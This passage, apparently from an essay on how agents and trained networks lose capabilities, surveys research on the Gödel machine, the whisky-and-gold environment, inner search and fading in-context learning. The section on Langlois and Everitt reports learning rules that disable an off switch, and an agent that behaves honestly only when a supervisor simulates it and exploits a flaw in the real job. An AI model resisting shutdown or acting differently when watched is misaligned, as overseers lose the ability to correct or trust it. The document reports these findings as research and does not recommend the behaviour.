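| 100 | 100 | 99 | 80 |
| 140 | 140 | 138.6 | 140 |
| 200 | 200 | 198 | 230 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 1,430 |

With 100 steps left, deleting the searcher is provably best. The search can't finish in time for the machine to use the new routine, so no plan can earn more than 1 per step. Only a machine without the searcher earns that much at every step. With more than 140 steps left, searching first is better.

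A longer life postpones the deletion in this example but doesn't prevent it. Once the machine with 1,000 steps has installed the new routine, it has 900 steps left and nothing more to find, so it should delete the searcher. For the searcher to last, there must still be something worth finding, for instance because new problems keep arising in the environment. Even then, near the end of its life the machine may not have time to benefit from another discovery.

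Schmidhuber gives an example in which a long life leads a machine to add capability. A machine that will live for 100 years might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware. If it receives no reward during those ten years, the new hardware has to raise its yearly reward by only about 11 per cent to make up the loss. If the machine lived for only 12 years, its yearly reward would have to become six times as high.

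### Pausing and deleting

The proof compares deletion with carrying on as before, not with every other way of saving the same resources. This matters when the machine's running time is uncertain. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that it will run for 100 steps and a 1 per cent chance that it will run for 1,000. Its best plan is to pause the searcher and resume the search only if the machine is still running after 100 steps. This plan is worth 111.8, compared with 109 for deletion and 93.5 for searching from the start.

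Both pausing and deleting are better than searching from the start. If the searcher finds the proof for deletion first, the machine has to compare deleting now with searching on until it finds the proof for pausing. Each step of that search reduces reward by nearly 0.2, and pausing yields only 2.8 more than deleting. If finding the proof would take more than about 15 steps, the machine gets more reward by deleting the searcher at once. The deletion is then globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense, though a machine that already had the proof for pausing would have kept the searcher.

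Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed rule, which allows any change that the machine can prove will not make things worse. Suppose the searcher runs on a spare processor, takes no resources from the rest of the machine, and has nothing left to find. Deleting it would not change the machine's utility, so the relaxed rule permits the deletion, although the strict rule forbids it. A machine with the relaxed rule might therefore lose its searcher for no gain.

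### What the axioms leave out

The need for proof gives the searcher some protection, because the machine continues to search unless it can prove that deletion is better. In a complicated environment, it may be very hard to prove that nothing worth finding is left, which supports Schmidhuber's view that the machine will often keep its searcher. But the machine must also forgo improvements that it can't prove are beneficial. And if the axioms contradict each other, standard logic allows the machine to prove anything, including that it should delete its searcher.

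The proof protects only what the utility function counts. Schmidhuber addresses the worry that a first change might lead to destructive later ones. He says the machine makes the first change only if it is provably useful once all the later changes are taken into account. Like the realistic chess agent, the machine also uses its present utility function to evaluate any new one. But "useful" here means only that the change raises expected utility. If the owner plans to give the machine a different job after step T, and the axioms don't mention it, the machine doesn't take into account the abilities that job will need.

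The stated lifetime may be wrong. If the axioms give the machine a lifetime of 100 steps, it can correctly prove from them that it should delete its searcher. If the owner then leaves it running for 1,000 steps, it earns 1,000 instead of 1,430. Had the axioms allowed for a chance above about 0.3 per cent of running for 1,000 steps, pausing would have been worth more than deletion.

Environment axioms can fail in the same way. Suppose they imply that the lever will always give reward, so the machine deletes everything except the routine that presses it, and then the lever breaks. The machine keeps pressing because it no longer has the software to discover anything else. The designers could have given it axioms that allow for several possible environments, including some in which levers break, and the proof would then have had to include the value of being able to respond. Without such axioms,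 the machine loses reward as well as capability, so the deletion is an accident even though every step of the proof is valid.

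## Agents that damage themselves by mistake

An agent can also lose a capability by mistake and get nothing in return. Its reward then falls along with its capability, so a reward maximiser with accurate beliefs would have avoided the loss. An observer who sees only the agent's behaviour may be unable to distinguish such an accident from rewarded capability loss.

### Whisky and gold

In the code that Leike and colleagues released, the whisky and gold environment is a room three cells high and six cells wide. The agent starts in the top row, with the whisky in the next cell to its right and the gold three cells beyond that. Each move loses 1 point. The whisky gives 5 points once, and the gold gives 50 and ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 100 moves. Drinking the whisky raises the agent's exploration rate, the proportion of moves it makes at random, to 0.9 for the rest of the episode.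 A quarter of the random moves match the intended ones, so a drunk agent makes its intended move only 32.5 per cent of the time.

Going around the whisky takes six moves and earns 50 − 6 = 44. Going through it takes only four, so an agent that could drink without getting drunk would earn 50 + 5 − 4 = 51. A drunk agent needs about 32 more moves on average to get from the whisky to the gold, or about 33 in total, even if it always tries to take the best route. It therefore earns about 50 + 5 − 33 = 22, half what it would earn by going around.

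Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a deep-learning version of Q-learning, for a million steps in this room, and it learned to drink. When they replaced its learning rule with another one, called Sarsa, it learned to walk around the whisky. Both rules keep an estimate, Q, of the return that follows each action in each situation. After every move, they shift the estimate for that move towards a target:

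Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q among the actions available next)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action the agent actually takes next)

Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it estimates what the best policy would earn if the agent could follow it, whatever the agent actually does. From the whisky cell, the best policy would go straight to the gold in three moves, so Q-learning values the rest of the trip at 47. The agent can observe that it is drunk, but its estimates for a drunk agent still assume perfectly chosen moves. Sarsa is on-policy, meaning it learns from the agent's actual behaviour, including the staggering, so its estimate for the rest of the trip approaches 18.

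The difference is a matter of degree. Rainbow normally adds up several real rewards before relying on an estimate, but Leike and colleagues switched this feature off for their tests. They found that with three real rewards in each target, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

### The bonus that would justify drinking

Suppose the whisky gave a different bonus, b. A drunk agent would earn about 17 + b, so drinking would increase its return if b were above about 27. (The limit of 100 moves raises this to nearly 28, because a few drunk agents run out of time.)

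| Bonus for the whisky | Return from the detour | Return from drinking, as Q-learning estimates it | Actual return from drinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 46 | 17 |
| 5 | 44 | 51 | 22 |
| 30 | 44 | 76 | 47 |

With a bonus of 30, the agent earns more by giving up control of its movements for the rest of the episode. The drink does the same damage as before, but drinking it is now a case of rewarded capability loss, at least until the environment resets.

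Q-learning drinks the whisky in all three rows. The whisky is on the shortest path, so an agent that ignores the damage would drink it even for a bonus of −1. Such an agent harms itself by mistake for any bonus between −2 and 27. Above 27, drinking is the right choice, but the agent still makes it without accounting for the damage. The agent drinks in both cases, so one has to compare the returns with and without drinking to tell them apart.

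The threshold depends mainly on how much the task penalises delay. A drunk agent nearly always finds the gold in the end, so the bonus has to make up for about 27 extra moves at 1 point each. Making the gold more valuable would hardly change the threshold. If each move lost only 0.1 points, the threshold would fall to a little over 4, and the existing bonus of 5 would make getting drunk the best policy rather than a mistake. A designer might reduce the penalty in this way to encourage careful behaviour.

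### Learning rules that ignore interference

Leike and colleagues explained their result by the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that what matters is which action the learning rule uses. They studied tasks in which something changes the agent's action after the policy has chosen it, such as a damaged motor, a supervisor's override or a drink. In these tasks, Virtual Sarsa learns from the next action the policy chooses, while Empirical Sarsa learns from the next action the agent carries out. Both are on-policy, but Langlois and Everitt proved that Virtual Sarsa arrives at the same estimates as Q-learning, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Virtual Sarsa and Q-learning both learn the policy that would be best if nothing interfered with the agent.

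Langlois and Everitt tested these rules in a smaller whisky room, two cells by four, where a drunk agent's random moves tend to lead away from the gold. They also tested an evolution strategy, which tries out varied policies and uses only their total rewards to find better ones. In a second environment, the agent must pass through a cell where an off switch has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it for good. It can disable the switch by first making a detour to press a button.

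| Learning rule | Drinks the whisky? | Disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | No | Yes |

No rule did what its designers would want in both environments. An agent that ignores interference learns neither to avoid damage nor to resist its supervisor. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can sometimes get an agent that avoids damage without resisting its supervisor by choosing what the agent records. If the record contains the move that a drunk agent intended instead of the move it made, Q-learning treats the staggering as part of the environment. The agent then learns that trying to go right after drinking usually fails, and it avoids the whisky. When a supervisor overrides the agent, the designer can still record the move it actually made, so that the agent goes on ignoring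 the override.

Training that ignores interference can even reduce an agent's reward. In another of their tasks, the agent chooses between doing a job for real and doing it in simulation, and one time in ten it gets the other one. The real job gives 2 points and the simulated one gives 0, but in both the agent can get 1 more point by exploiting a flaw. Before the real job, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the agent exploits the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor forces it to abort the job, which loses 3 points. The Q-learning agent at first behaved honestly, without exploiting the flaw, which earns 1.8 points on average. It then learned to exploit the flaw everywhere, and its average fell to −2.6 because the supervisor kept catching it. The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest average reward, 2.7, which is to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit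 the flaw in the real job.

The Q-learning agent lost no ability in that task. But the argument that reward can favour capability loss applies to processes that rank agents by expected reward, and some widely used learning rules do not always follow that ranking when something interferes with the agent's actions. These rules can keep abilities that lower reward as well as remove abilities that raise it. For example, if a faulty planner sometimes overrode a good rule, Q-learning would assign no benefit to removing the planner, because it calculates values as if every later move will be the best one.

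### Discovering the danger from one-bit warnings

Gallego tested whether language models could discover such dangers from very little experience. The models read a description of the room that called the whisky an "item" worth 5 points but left out its effect on later moves. In each of three rounds, a model planned three episodes, reviewed the results and rewrote a short set of rules, which was all it carried into the next round. A monitor marked each step as dangerous or not, without giving a reason. Gallego ran the test three times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three times with Gemini 3 Flash.

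With these warnings, both models ended every run on 44 points. After the first round, Sonnet had a rule to treat the whisky cell as a wall. Sonnet did just as well when half of the harmless steps also set off warnings. Models that kept fixed instructions and reviewed nothing went on drinking and scored 1 point, which is the 5 for the whisky minus 1 for each of four moves. They had to write out all their moves in advance, so they couldn't correct their course once the random moves began.

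Reviewing the reward was enough in this room without the warnings, but the warnings made a difference where the reward left out the damage. In another environment, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the quickest route involves pushing it into a corner, where it stays for good. This earns 45 visible points but only 35 on the hidden score that includes the damage. A slower route earns 43 on both. In the typical run, models that saw only their reward pushed the box into the corner, and models that received warnings took the slower route.

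A whisky bonus of 60 would create the same situation in the first room. The warning would then be the only reason not to drink, so an agent needs some signal besides its reward to learn that its designers object to a loss that earns reward.

### How a small error can grow

An agent that rewrites itself can also deteriorate through a series of small mistakes. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* contains a theorem about agents that don't quite choose the best action. Each step gives a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts the future by a factor γ. At the start, its expected return is at most ε below the best possible. The theorem assumes modification-independence and limits how much worse the agent's policy at step t can be, on average, than its original policy would be from that step on:

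loss at step t ≤ min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The first term of the bound follows from discounting. The agent discounts later losses, so a loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1)δ at the start. The agent's whole error at the start is at most ε, so δ is at most ε/γ^(t−1). The second term is the total utility available, which is the most any agent can lose. When ε = 0 the loss is zero, as in Everitt and colleagues' theorem for perfect agents.

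With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit grows about tenfold every 22 steps:

| Step | Weight of that step at the start | Largest possible loss from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.098 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 0.0097 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 0.00096 | 10 |

The maximum is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the agent may have lost all future reward by step 67. This could happen if each version of the agent installs the next, the first 66 versions earn 1 per step, and all later ones earn nothing. Discounted to the first step, the loss is only 0.0096, which is within the permitted error.

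An agent that can't rewrite itself is safer only if its error stays below ε in every situation it reaches. This may be reasonable to assume, because its decision procedure doesn't change. A self-modifying agent, by contrast, may have replaced the procedure that kept its error small.

The theorem describes the worst case. An agent reaches the limit only if its errors fall exactly where discounting hides them. The model also gives the agent unlimited power to rewrite itself and leaves out any person who might notice the decline and repair it. But the limit applies to an average over possible histories, so an unlucky agent can do worse. For example, it could accept a successor that fails completely after an observation that has a one in a thousand chance of occurring. The expected loss at the start is 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, but if the observation occurs at the first step, the agent loses everything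 from the second step on.

Less discounting slows the decline. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the possible loss at step 67 is only 0.02, and it doesn't reach its maximum of 100 until about step 917. If the discount factor reflects what the owner cares about, even the worst case matters little, because the total discounted loss is at most ε. The loss does matter if the designers care about the distant future and used discounting only to make the calculations manageable.

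The paper also considers agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong utilities, beliefs or discount factors. These errors don't accumulate in the same way, because such an agent never installs a successor that it judges to be worse. If its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step, it can lose at most 0.2, however long it runs. If its beliefs about the next observation are wrong by up to 0.01, the limit is about 1.65. Until about step 50, that is more than the imperfect optimiser can lose on average, so wrong beliefs may be the bigger risk for a short-lived agent.

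The collapse at step 67 is an accident because it lowers the agent's return, but with a tiny amount of upkeep, losing the planner would raise the return. Suppose the agent will need its planner only from step 67 onwards, and keeping it until then lowers its reward by 0.001 per step. Deleting the planner at the start saves upkeep worth 0.0100 and leads to a later loss worth 0.0096, so even a perfect optimiser would delete it. The theorem does not cover this case, because modification-independence rules out upkeep.

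### The anvil problem

An agent may also fail to foresee damage because it does not represent itself as something that can break. The idealised agent AIXI has no model of itself and is separate from its environment, as a player is separate from a video game. *Embedded Agency* calls such agents "dualistic". *Anvil Problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that AIXI would eventually drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". AIXI cannot represent the possibility that an event in the outside world could change the computation that chooses its actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) rigorously analyses the failures commonly attributed to AIXI as an agent inside its world.

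An agent that drinks the whisky starts the next episode sober and can compare the results, but an agent crushed by an anvil collects no more data and so cannot learn from the mistake. *The Problem with AIXI* discusses training an agent with barely safe damage. For example, engineers might hold a magnet to a fuse so that the agent notices its right arm slowing down. After enough of these lessons, the agent might learn how its hardware affects its behaviour before it faces damage that could destroy it.

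Such lessons may not carry over to the most important part, the computer that chooses AIXI's actions. AIXI can treat a slow arm as a fact about its environment, just as a driver learns that a car has weak brakes. Damage to the computer is different because AIXI's models are built on the assumption that it will keep choosing actions.

One reply is that an agent could learn to protect the computer it runs on without understanding that it runs there, because its reward drops whenever the computer is damaged. Similarly, people who believe the mind is separate from the body still avoid falling anvils, because they have felt pain and seen others get hurt. This kind of learning would work for gradual or familiar damage, but not for fatal damage unlike anything the agent has experienced.

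An agent with no model of its own hardware also can't see the benefits of losing part of it, such as the memory freed or upkeep saved by deleting its planner. Teaching it how its hardware works would help keep it from damaging itself by mistake, but would also let it discover when deleting its planner would increase its reward.

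## How training and evolution remove search and learning

A trained network can lose the ability to learn or plan without any agent deciding to remove it. In an earlier example, a network choosing between two levers had learned to switch after a few failures. Suppose the good lever pays out 70 per cent of the time, the bad one never does, and the two occasionally swap. A simple rule that switches levers only after five failures in a row does almost as well as the network. The good lever fails five times in a row only about 0.2 per cent of the time, so the rule rarely switches by mistake.

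Even a small network may perform 10,000 multiplications per pull, while the rule only counts failures up to five. If computation reduces reward at all, a process that compares the two will tend to select the rule. But the rule works only for the task it was written for. If the payout rate drops to 20 per cent, the good lever will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and the rule will keep abandoning it. A network trained on many payout rates could adjust. If the levers stop swapping and the good one is on the left, even the rule is unnecessary, because "always pull the left lever" earns just as much.

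### Distilling a planner into stored responses

Engineers remove planning on purpose when they distil a planner. They let the planner act in many situations, record its choices, and train a faster system to make the same choices without planning. AlphaZero's search considers tens of thousands of positions before each move, but the program also has a policy network that suggests moves directly. Ivan Vendrov notes in the discussion of the essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that AlphaZero's training teaches this network to imitate the outcome of the search. The improved network then guides the next round of search, which produces better moves to imitate.

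After training, an engineer could delete the search and keep the network, though how much performance would fall depends on the task. Jessica Hamrick and colleagues reported in 2020 that planning helped MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero, mostly during training, by giving it better moves to imitate and better experience to learn from. Tests of the finished agent may therefore miss most of planning's benefit. They also found that simple, shallow search did as well as more elaborate planning except in the hardest reasoning tasks.

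Distillation can make it worth deleting the warehouse robot's planner even when the shelves move more often. The robot's old rule, "follow the main aisle", earned 0.8 per step. Suppose a rule distilled from the planner earns 0.95 because it stores a good route for almost every trip. Deleting the planner is then better than planning at every step if the chance of the shelves moving is below about 4 per cent per step, compared with 1.6 per cent for the old rule.

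Good stored responses make the planner less necessary from day to day, but a planner that can replace them after a change is also worth more when it is idle. If the shelves have a 1 per cent chance of moving, and the planner can distil a new rule immediately after each move, deleting the planner is better than leaving it idle only if its upkeep is above about 0.078 per step. With the old rule, the limit was 0.063.

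### The dispute over inner search

Engineers choose what to keep in distillation, but in ordinary training this depends on the algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters. Researchers disagree about whether such algorithms favour networks that search.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave two reasons to expect that training sometimes produces networks that search. The first is compression. Suppose a network must get through one maze with 1,000 junctions, each with two exits. A list of the correct turns takes 1,000 bits. If a program that can solve any maze takes only 500 bits, a training process that favours short programs will produce the general one, even when the training data contains only one maze.

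The second reason is the variety of tasks. In their simple model, training has a total amount of optimisation P to spend, measured in bits. It can spend some of this on building a search procedure, and the rest on tuning responses to each of N different tasks. If the procedure contributes x bits to whatever task the network is facing, and building it takes f(x) bits, the total for each task is

(P − f(x)) / N + x

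Tuned responses have to share the training effort among all the tasks, while the search procedure can apply its full strength to each one. For example, suppose P = 100 and f(x) = x²:

| Number of tasks | Best amount of inner search | Total per task with search | Total per task without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

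Search accounts for almost everything the network achieves with 100 tasks, but it adds 1 per cent or less with one or two, so even a small penalty for running it would outweigh that gain. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of tic-tac-toe, where following simple rules is enough to play perfectly. They also expect a penalty on running time to discourage search, because training would then produce useful rules in advance instead of leaving that work to the finished network.

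The model describes what training would produce from scratch. It doesn't show that training would remove an existing search procedure when the number of tasks falls from 100 to two, because that procedure takes no further effort to build. Training would remove it only if keeping it also had a continuing disadvantage.

Vendrov's essay argues that search does have such a disadvantage in modern networks. A programmer usually looks for the shortest program that solves a problem, and with unlimited computing time that is often some form of search. Training instead adjusts a computation of fixed size, for example one with at most 50 sequential steps and 100 kilobytes of working memory. In the maze, a search program might have to visit thousands of junctions, and 50 steps may not be enough. The list of turns is longer than the search program but takes almost no time to use, and a large network has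 plenty of room to store it. On this view, the network does better by using its fixed amount of computation to produce good responses than by using it to compare candidates.

Vendrov allows that a network may still have to search mazes that change at random, because they offer few shortcuts. The argument also does not rule out other goal-directed processes, such as a thermostat's constant correction of the temperature. The compression argument might apply more strongly to evolution, because a genome has much less room for stored responses than a large network does.

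*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* quotes John Wentworth in favour of the compression argument, but he rejected this picture of search. He called listing possible actions and checking each one "wildly inefficient" and argued that general-purpose search can work in other ways. For example, a courier who has to cross a river can first choose a bridge, ignoring traffic, and then use the same method to plan the route to it. Rules of thumb about bridges and traffic help with almost any destination in town. Wentworth thought training should favour a compact procedure that can break many different problems into parts and solve each part in the same way.

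Part of the disagreement is about what counts as search. Vendrov would not use the word for a method that considers only a few dozen possibilities and relies mostly on abstraction and analogy, as people often do. For capability loss, whether the network can solve new problems matters more than whether its method counts as search. According to *Searching for Search*, a later essay, researchers have very little idea which algorithms to expect neural networks to learn. The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied is evidence that training can produce a planner nobody built in, but Sokoban is the kind of puzzle where Vendrov would expect few shortcuts.

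If Wentworth is right, many tasks use the same search procedure, so training on any of them helps preserve it. Search is then at risk of gradual loss mainly when the tasks become few and familiar. If Vendrov is right, search is at a disadvantage even when tasks are fairly varied, because training can keep finding better uses for the same computation.

### When it is better not to learn

Learning also takes time that an agent could spend earning reward. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out when this makes a fixed behaviour better than learning. Their agent lives for T pulls and chooses between two levers. The safe lever always gives a reward of 0. The risky lever has an average reward μ, which is fixed for the agent's lifetime but varies between lifetimes around a mean of −1. Individual rewards vary around μ, so the agent may need several pulls to estimate it.

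If the agent tests the risky lever n times and then chooses whichever lever looks better, its expected total reward is

−n + (T − n) × E[μ × p(μ̂ > 0)]

Here μ̂ is the agent's estimate of μ after the tests, and p(μ̂ > 0) is the probability that it will choose the risky lever. The first term is the average loss from testing, and the second is the benefit, over the remaining pulls, of what the agent learns. An agent that never tests gets 0.

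The table applies this formula to a case where μ has a standard deviation of 1 between lifetimes, so the risky lever is better in about 16 per cent of them.

| Lifetime in pulls | Standard deviation of single rewards | Best number of tests | Expected gain over never testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3 | about 22 | 25 |

The risky lever is as likely to be better in the third row as in the second, and finding out would be just as valuable. But finding out would take so many pulls that the agent would have too few left to benefit. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that agents should hard-code behaviours that always work, as well as those too complex to learn in the time available.

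They then trained recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, on 400 combinations of these two kinds of variation. The networks received their previous action, their previous reward and the time, which gave them everything they needed to learn within a lifetime. In some conditions they learned to test the risky lever, and in others they always chose the safe one. The boundary between these conditions moved with the length of the lifetime, roughly as the formula predicts.

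Near this boundary, the outcome depended partly on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with different starting parameters in a condition where learning was slightly better. Some learned to test the risky lever, while others never touched it. The second group did not undergo rewarded capability loss, because a learner would have earned more. Training had settled on a worse policy that small changes didn't improve.

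A second experiment used a 6 × 6 maze with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, the middle one could be in any of five places, and the largest in any of 11. Networks trained with short lifetimes walked straight to the small reward every time. Those with longer lifetimes explored for the middle reward, and then for the largest. Networks did worse when tested with a different lifetime from the one they had trained with. If engineers train a robot to adapt quickly, for instance to avoid damage in the real world, the short training lifetime may teach it not to explore at all.

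These experiments show that reward can favour not learning, but a network that could learn and didn't would have earned as much as one with a fixed habit. The networks also began with random behaviour, so those that ended up with a fixed habit may never have been able to learn.

### Learning that appears and then fades

In-context learning is a clearer case of an ability that training first creates and then removes. A network learns in context when it uses examples in its input to do a new task, without any change to its parameters. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled images and an unlabelled ninth. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a matching image and copy its label. But each character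 kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels of all 1,600 characters.

The researchers tested which method the network used by giving it characters with new labels, chosen at random for each input. Only a network that learned from the examples could do better than chance. In a separate test, the examples did not include the right character, so only memorised labels helped.

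In-context learning appeared first, then slowly faded as memorisation improved. The training loss, which measures the network's error on the training task, kept falling. Earlier experiments with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, so they did not show the decline. Singh and colleagues trained most of their networks for up to 50 million steps. They warn that developers might not notice an ability fading this gradually.

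The network already labelled its training images correctly, so it could improve only by becoming more confident. If the probability it gives to the right label rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, its loss falls from about 0.010 to 0.001, but its accuracy stays the same. Singh and colleagues suggest that copying from a similar image leaves a little uncertainty, because the network's matching is never perfectly sharp. The network can give a higher probability to a label it has memorised. It may therefore have lost a general ability in exchange for a gain that the accuracy score didn't show.

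The loss happened in networks of different depths, and with data made from the word representations of a language model. Several changes slowed it:

- With more characters to memorise, the ability reached a higher peak and faded more slowly.
- When some characters were moderately more common than others, as words are in natural language, the ability appeared much later and then faded slowly. With extreme differences, it never appeared.
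- Wider networks, which have more room for both methods, kept more of the ability.
- A penalty on large parameters, called L2 regularisation, seemed to stop the decline altogether, although too strong a penalty brought it back.

The effect of width suggests that memorisation and in-context learning compete for space in the network, which would make the space each one uses a form of upkeep. But a wider network might be better at in-context learning for other reasons. To check, the researchers trained networks on tasks that allowed only one of the two methods. Extra width consistently improved memorisation but not in-context learning, which supports the idea that they compete.

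### What the network keeps

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied the inner workings of a smaller network with only two layers. The network received two labelled images and had to label a third, with characters drawn from a set of 12,800. When in-context learning faded, a hybrid method replaced it. The network had memorised each character's label, but it could use this knowledge only if the right label appeared somewhere in the input.

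Both methods used almost the same second layer, which finds a label in the input and copies it to the output, but the first layer changed. While the network learned from context, parts of the first layer connected each label to the image before it. Later, the same parts attended to each item separately, so the link between image and label disappeared. The two methods coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training inputs, as the network shifted from the first method to the second.

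The researchers then took the second layer as it was at the end of training and reused it in a network that could succeed only by learning from context. This network learned quickly, while one trained from scratch struggled. The original network had lost the ability to learn from context but kept a part that made it easier to rebuild. An engineer who tested only whether retraining was quick might wrongly conclude that the whole ability had been hidden in the network.

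They also described the competition in a small mathematical model. In simplified form, its loss is

Loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α × C

E₁ is the error of in-context learning, E₂ is the error of the method that replaces it, and μ (unrelated to the lever's average reward above) is a small disadvantage that in-context learning can never overcome. C measures how much the separate parts of the two methods are present together, and α is how strongly they interfere. The first term falls to zero if the replacement makes no errors. If α is greater than zero, the loss then falls further as in-context learning disappears. If α is zero, the loss is already as low as possible, so there is no pressure to remove in-context learning, just as there is none to remove an idle planner with no upkeep.

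In the model, if μ is zero, both methods can do the task perfectly, and the one that develops faster becomes dominant. Singh and colleagues therefore removed in-context learning's disadvantage by including an exact copy of the unlabelled image among the examples. In-context learning then persisted, and in a 12-layer network it showed no sign of decline for as long as training ran. But if the hybrid method had already formed completely by itself, in-context learning did not emerge when the researchers switched to data that allowed both methods.

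### Why the general method comes first

Another explanation needs only one mechanism. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares networks with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that every new problem comes from the training data, while the general one allows for any problem of the same kind. Memorising gives a lower training loss but is more complex when there are many problems to store. At first, a preference for simplicity favours the general method. As training continues, evidence for memorising accumulates and eventually outweighs its complexity.

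A mathematical model based on this trade-off, with three adjustable parameters, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly in three tasks. It also predicted that the time until memorisation takes over grows faster than the number of training problems. More variety can therefore delay the loss for a long time, even if it doesn't prevent it.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, found that the general method can be an unfinished version of the memorising one. Their network must infer a linear rule from a few noisy examples and apply it to a new input. In one dimension, suppose the training data contains only lines with slopes of 1 and 3, and the network is given two points at x = 1, both at height 1.8. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the memorising solution averages the two known slopes, weighted by how well each fits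 the points, and predicts a slope of about 1.08. The general solution, which assumes slopes vary around zero, estimates 1.6. If the true slope is 1.8, the general solution is much closer, but it would do worse on the two slopes in the training data.

Turnbull and Simon studied kernel machines, which are simpler learners that combine fixed features of the input. As the amount of data grew, these learners first picked up the average training problem, then something close to the general solution, and finally the details that pulled their predictions towards particular training problems. Their error on training problems fell throughout, while their error on new problems fell and then rose. The evidence for the final stage is partly theoretical, because reaching it can take far more data than the experiments used. But Turnbull and Simon also delayed memorisation substantially in transformers,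 the networks behind language models, by removing the details the theory identifies while keeping the number of training problems the same.

This explanation weakens the analogy with an agent that deletes a planner, because if the general method is an early stage of the memorising one, no separate part has to compete with another or be switched off. The ability to handle new problems still falls as reward on the training task rises, and this counts as rewarded capability loss if the fall helps improve the score.

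The design of the network also affects how much in-context learning is lost. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the character experiment with three 12-layer designs: an ordinary network, one that used the same four layers three times, and one that began with four layers and grew by copying them. In all three, in-context learning rose early and then gradually declined, but the two designs that reused layers kept more of it and memorised less than the ordinary one. In language models with about 3 billion parameters, both designs gained more from additional context than an ordinary model did, though that comparison didn't test whether the ability would fade with longer training.

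Most of this evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks. Singh and colleagues point out that natural language has many different words, some far more common than others, and that both properties can delay the loss. A language model also receives inputs for which memorised answers are not enough, so its training may keep rewarding the ability.

### Evolution and the cost of learning

Evolution can also remove an ability that an animal doesn't need, if having it reduces the number of surviving offspring. To test whether learning ability has such a disadvantage, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies over many generations to learn which of two foods had been bitter and avoid laying eggs on it. In 2003 they reported that when food was scarce, the larvae of these flies competed less well than larvae from lines not bred for learning. The larvae weren't using the ability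 in this contest, so the disadvantage resembles that of an agent maintaining a planner it doesn't use. However, breeding can change several traits together, so the experiment doesn't show exactly what made the larvae worse competitors.

In an environment with nothing to learn, a cost like this would favour flies that learn less well. Lange and Sprekeler cite biological work that found the benefit of learning depends on how much the environment changes and how predictable it is. If it constantly changes in unpredictable ways, what an animal learns may soon be useless.

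Learning can also help evolution replace learned behaviour with inborn behaviour. Suppose a bird lives for 100 days and must learn ten parts of a feeding technique, at one day each. If it can't feed properly until it has all ten, it has 90 days to use the technique. A mutation that makes one part inborn gives it 91 days, about 1 per cent more. Further mutations can each add another part, until the whole technique is inborn and the bird has all 100 days. In a bird that couldn't learn, the first nine mutations would bring no benefit, because the bird would have no way to acquire the remaining parts.

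This is a form of the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin described in 1896. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) mentions in its footnotes a proposed link between this effect and a popular training method that looks for starting parameters from which a network can learn new tasks quickly. In both cases, a slow process changes the starting point of a fast one, so the fast one has less to learn.

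An inborn feeding technique removes one reason for the bird to keep its ability to learn, but doesn't by itself make the bird worse at learning other things. Selection will reduce that ability only if it also has a disadvantage, as in the flies. The bird may still need it to learn about predators or mates, much as a network with many tasks may keep a search procedure that wouldn't be worth keeping for any one of them.

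### Whether training can reach the loss

Training might never produce an agent without a planner, even if such an agent would earn the most reward. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens behaviour that has already occurred. Some algorithms are proven to find the best policy eventually, but the proofs assume that the agent explores its options thoroughly. In Turner's example, a very rewarding drug is on the other side of the world. An algorithm that calculated the value of every situation would eventually send the agent to get it. Training would not push a real agent towards a drug it had never tried, and an agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

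The same objection applies to an agent that could delete its planner with a single command. If it never gives the command during training, the reward for doing so has no effect on its policy. An agent in the Simpleton Gambit might always refuse the offer, even though accepting would bring the highest reward, because it has never accepted before.

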